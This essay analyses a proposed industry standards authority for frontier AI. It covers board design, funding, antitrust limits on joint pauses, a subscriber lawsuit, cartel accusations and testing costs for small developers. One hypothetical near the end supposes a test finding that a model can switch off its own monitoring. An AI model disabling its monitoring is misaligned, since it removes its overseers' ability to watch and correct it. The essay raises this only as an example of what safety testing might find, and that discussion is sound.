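Even with these powers, critics accuse FINRA of being too lenient. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, as saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but did not use it in the first year. SLCG, a consulting firm, found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label, although SLCG advises lawyers in securities cases and so has some interest in finding fault.

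In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare an industry-funded AI regulator to the credit-rating agencies that lost the public's trust in 2008. Those agencies were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA tries to limit this conflict of interest by requiring its board to have more public members than industry members. Hassabis wanted the same for AI, but the three companies have not published any rules for SAFA's board.

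### What the authority would do

The reported plan gives SAFA four jobs. *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak*, in the Turkish daily Dünya, describes several of them in detail.

| Job | What SAFA would settle | The present situation |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | What outside testers examine and how they judge the results | Each developer follows its own safety framework |
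| Incident reporting | Which incidents count as serious and what developers share about them | Developers can classify the same kind of event differently |
| Auditor qualifications | The expertise, equipment and security an auditor needs | A developer can call almost any outside review independent |
| Earlier promises | What a developer has to do in practice to keep them | Most promises are vague |

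The working group hasn't decided whether SAFA should also run tests itself. Some of its members doubt that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has enough resources to do the testing alone. SAFA's enforcement powers are also unknown (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*), and nothing comparable to INPO's scores and sanctions has emerged.

SAFA could affect spending the most by making earlier promises specific. For example, it could define the vague 2023 promise to advance safety research as devoting a minimum share of research computing to it, which auditors could check. Nothing in the reports suggests that the founders intend to do this.

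SAFA's work on auditor qualifications may come too late for the first audits. On 3 December, the six companies that signed the White House Accord promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The White House statement appears in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik International. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the six, so they will probably choose their auditors before SAFA decides who is qualified, which would give them a reason to write qualifications that those auditors already meet.

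### Who would pay

Hassabis wrote that funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because the body would have to hire excellent researchers and buy a lot of computing power. Neither his proposal nor the reports on SAFA contain a schedule of dues, a contribution formula or a minimum safety budget. The nearest thing is his suggestion that the body encourage developers to provide "sufficient resourcing for safety and security research", but he doesn't say how much would be sufficient.

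Even large contributions would overstate what SAFA added if its founders cut their own testing because SAFA was doing the work.

Nguyen and colleagues would spend industry money only on shared testing equipment and pay for writing the standards from other sources, so that developers don't finance the rules they have to follow. They also want each developer to commit both money and access to its models, including those it uses only internally, in a single agreement lasting several years. A developer that disliked a result could not then quietly withdraw either one. This would fix a weakness of voluntary testing, but it would also make SAFA less voluntary.

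### What an outsider would lose

SAFA's founders haven't settled its membership rules. 李 reports that they expect Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, to stay outside the first round of assessments. Those developers might come under the standards later if their models become capable enough.

For now, a developer outside the body would lose very little. Hassabis thinks developers would value the prestige of having a frontier model, but under his proposal a company would earn that status by building a model that scores highly enough on capability tests, even if it spent almost nothing on safety.

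Influence over the tests is probably worth more. If a later government made SAFA's tests compulsory, the members would already have shaped them. Large customers and insurers might also start asking for a certified audit. But an outsider could free ride on any test that SAFA published.

Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta may also have a commercial reason to hesitate, since it would be showing unreleased models to an organisation founded by three of its main rivals. Meta has accepted an outside auditor under the Accord, so it doesn't object to every kind of external check.

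Meta's position may be softening. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reported that in November Alexandr Wang, one of Meta's AI leaders, called for urgent progress on safety and doubted that people could control AI systems that improve themselves without limits. He did not endorse SAFA. The Democrats' victories in that month's midterm elections could matter more, because a Congress more likely to regulate AI gives every developer a stronger reason to show that voluntary standards work.

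### Agreeing on tests and agreeing to slow down

American antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree on. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

If three developers agree to use the same test for whether a model can hack into a bank, each still decides what to build, when to release it and what to charge, and customers can compare the results. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the developers would have a good defence. If the three instead agree not to train a more capable model for six months, customers get less than competition would have given them, and any effect on safety depends on that loss.

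Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, warns that a court could readily treat a joint pause as a restriction on output, a classic antitrust offence. The cooperative research law that helped Sematech excludes agreements to restrict output, so it doesn't solve this problem. Felstead suggests that Congress amend the law to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review.

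A good motive may not protect developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Developers would be making a very similar argument if they defended a joint pause by saying that competition makes them careless.

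The two kinds of agreement can also overlap. If developers promised not to release any model that failed a common test, and set a pass mark that no model could reach for a year, the test would work as a pause. Hassabis's proposal included both kinds, since his standards body could also coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough.

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers commit to common limits on their models' capability until researchers can understand and monitor the models better. The limits would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). Sam Altman endorsed the idea. The proposal is much closer to an agreed slowdown than to a shared test, so SAFA would face less legal risk if it had no part in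 it.

A common test shows developers how dangerous their models are, but it doesn't remove the pressure to skip precautions in a race. An agreement on speed might remove that pressure, but it would be harder to defend in court.

### Whether the companies need a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that developers didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, also saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei wanted developers to coordinate their speed, which carries much more legal risk than the safety discussions Lehane was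 talking about.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He feared that the combination would protect today's leading companies from new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* noted that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

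Ferguson had told an audience in August that competition between model developers was "pretty ferocious". Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reported that he cited their almost weekly releases as evidence. He saw the releases as a sign of a healthy market, while Amodei wanted the industry to slow down.

Most antitrust specialists who answered a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, although many would welcome government guidance. Developers can already request guidance through the Justice Department's business review procedure, in which companies describe their plans and the department states whether it intends to challenge them. General guidelines for cooperation between competitors would also help, but the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew theirs in December 2024.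 Felstead points out that Ferguson voted against withdrawing them.

A business review letter looks like an obvious step for SAFA's founders and would cost them little. But it would not stop a private lawsuit, and their customers have already filed one.

### The lawsuit and the charge of a cartel

On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (SpaceXAI) in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which they say makes a paid chatbot subscription less valuable. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day he published it. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own and object only to companies doing so together (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*).

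The claim's weak point is whether there was an agreement. Praising an essay does not commit anyone to following it, and Hassabis wrote at the time that the details still needed work. The suit threatens a joint pause more than it threatens SAFA's tests, but anything the companies write to each other about speed while setting up SAFA could become evidence in a similar case.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies writing them "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Cohere competes with these developers, but its worry is plausible because companies in other industries have used safety rules to exclude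 competitors.

In 1980, for example, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote a national safety code and vote to keep plastic conduit out of it. They won the vote narrowly. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that one of the steel companies was not immune from an antitrust claim by a plastic manufacturer.

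Supporters of a standards body can reply that open membership and published standards reduce the danger. If any developer can join and anyone can read the tests, the founders will find it harder to slip in a requirement that only they can meet. One specialist in the Chamber's survey thought a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under current law.

The reply is sound but incomplete. The steel companies succeeded because the association's membership was open, so they could enrol more voters. SAFA would also need to limit how many votes any company or group of companies could control, and preferably let independent members set a pass mark.

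Openness also weakens the incentive to join. Anyone can use a published test without paying dues, so the more SAFA opens up to answer the cartel accusation, the less it can reserve for members. SAFA could get around this by publishing the standards but charging non-members for services, such as the time of qualified testers.

### What testing costs a small developer

Common standards can favour large companies even if nobody intends them to, because much of the cost of testing doesn't depend on a developer's size. If tests, incident reports and an auditor cost every developer $20 million a year, small developers would spend a larger share of their revenue on them than large ones.

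| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $40 billion | $200 million |
| Cost if each pays for itself | $20 million (0.05% of revenue) | $20 million (10% of revenue) |
| Cost if they share the bill by revenue | $39.8 million (0.1% of revenue) | $0.2 million (0.1% of revenue) |

If each developer pays for its own testing, the burden on the small developer is 200 times as heavy. It might have to stop releasing frontier models or take the money from its safety research. If it had planned to spend $15 million on that research, testing could use up all of it.

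Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which should spare most start-ups and universities. But a small developer whose model just crossed the threshold would go from paying nothing to $20 million, so it might prefer to stay just below it. Exempting every small company would be worse, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous no matter who built it.

Sharing the bill by revenue treats small developers more fairly, but the large developer then pays nearly twice what its own tests cost. Because membership is voluntary, it could leave to save the difference. The body's founders might still accept the extra cost to bring in more developers and weaken the accusation that they are running a cartel. They would also have to agree on what counts as revenue, because Google and Meta earn most of theirs from advertising. A minimum fee like Sematech's could keep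 small developers out.

### Evidence that it raised safety spending

SAFA's founders could greatly improve the evidence on its effect by publishing audited figures for their 2025 and 2026 safety spending before SAFA opens. Even then, SAFA's effect would be hard to tell apart from the Accord's, because the Accord applies to all three founders and its deadlines fall around SAFA's planned launch.

Comparing the founders with Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which signed the Accord but did not found SAFA, would help to separate SAFA's effect from the Accord's. If safety spending grew much faster at the founders than at the other three, relative to research budgets, SAFA would be one plausible reason. The comparison could only be suggestive, because there are just three companies on each side and Nvidia mainly makes chips.

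Records of individual tests would be more convincing. For each serious problem that a SAFA test found, a developer could report whether its staff already knew about it, how it responded and how much that cost. Suppose a test shows that a model can switch off its monitoring, and the developer delays the release and spends $30 million on a fix. If its internal plans from the week before the test show that it was about to release the model unchanged, most of that $30 million is additional.

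The founders' first results would also be informative. If all three passed every test without changing anything, SAFA's standards would only describe what they already do, and any extra spending would have to come from developers that joined later. If at least one founder had to pay for new safeguards before it could pass, the standards would require more than the founders had chosen to do on their own.
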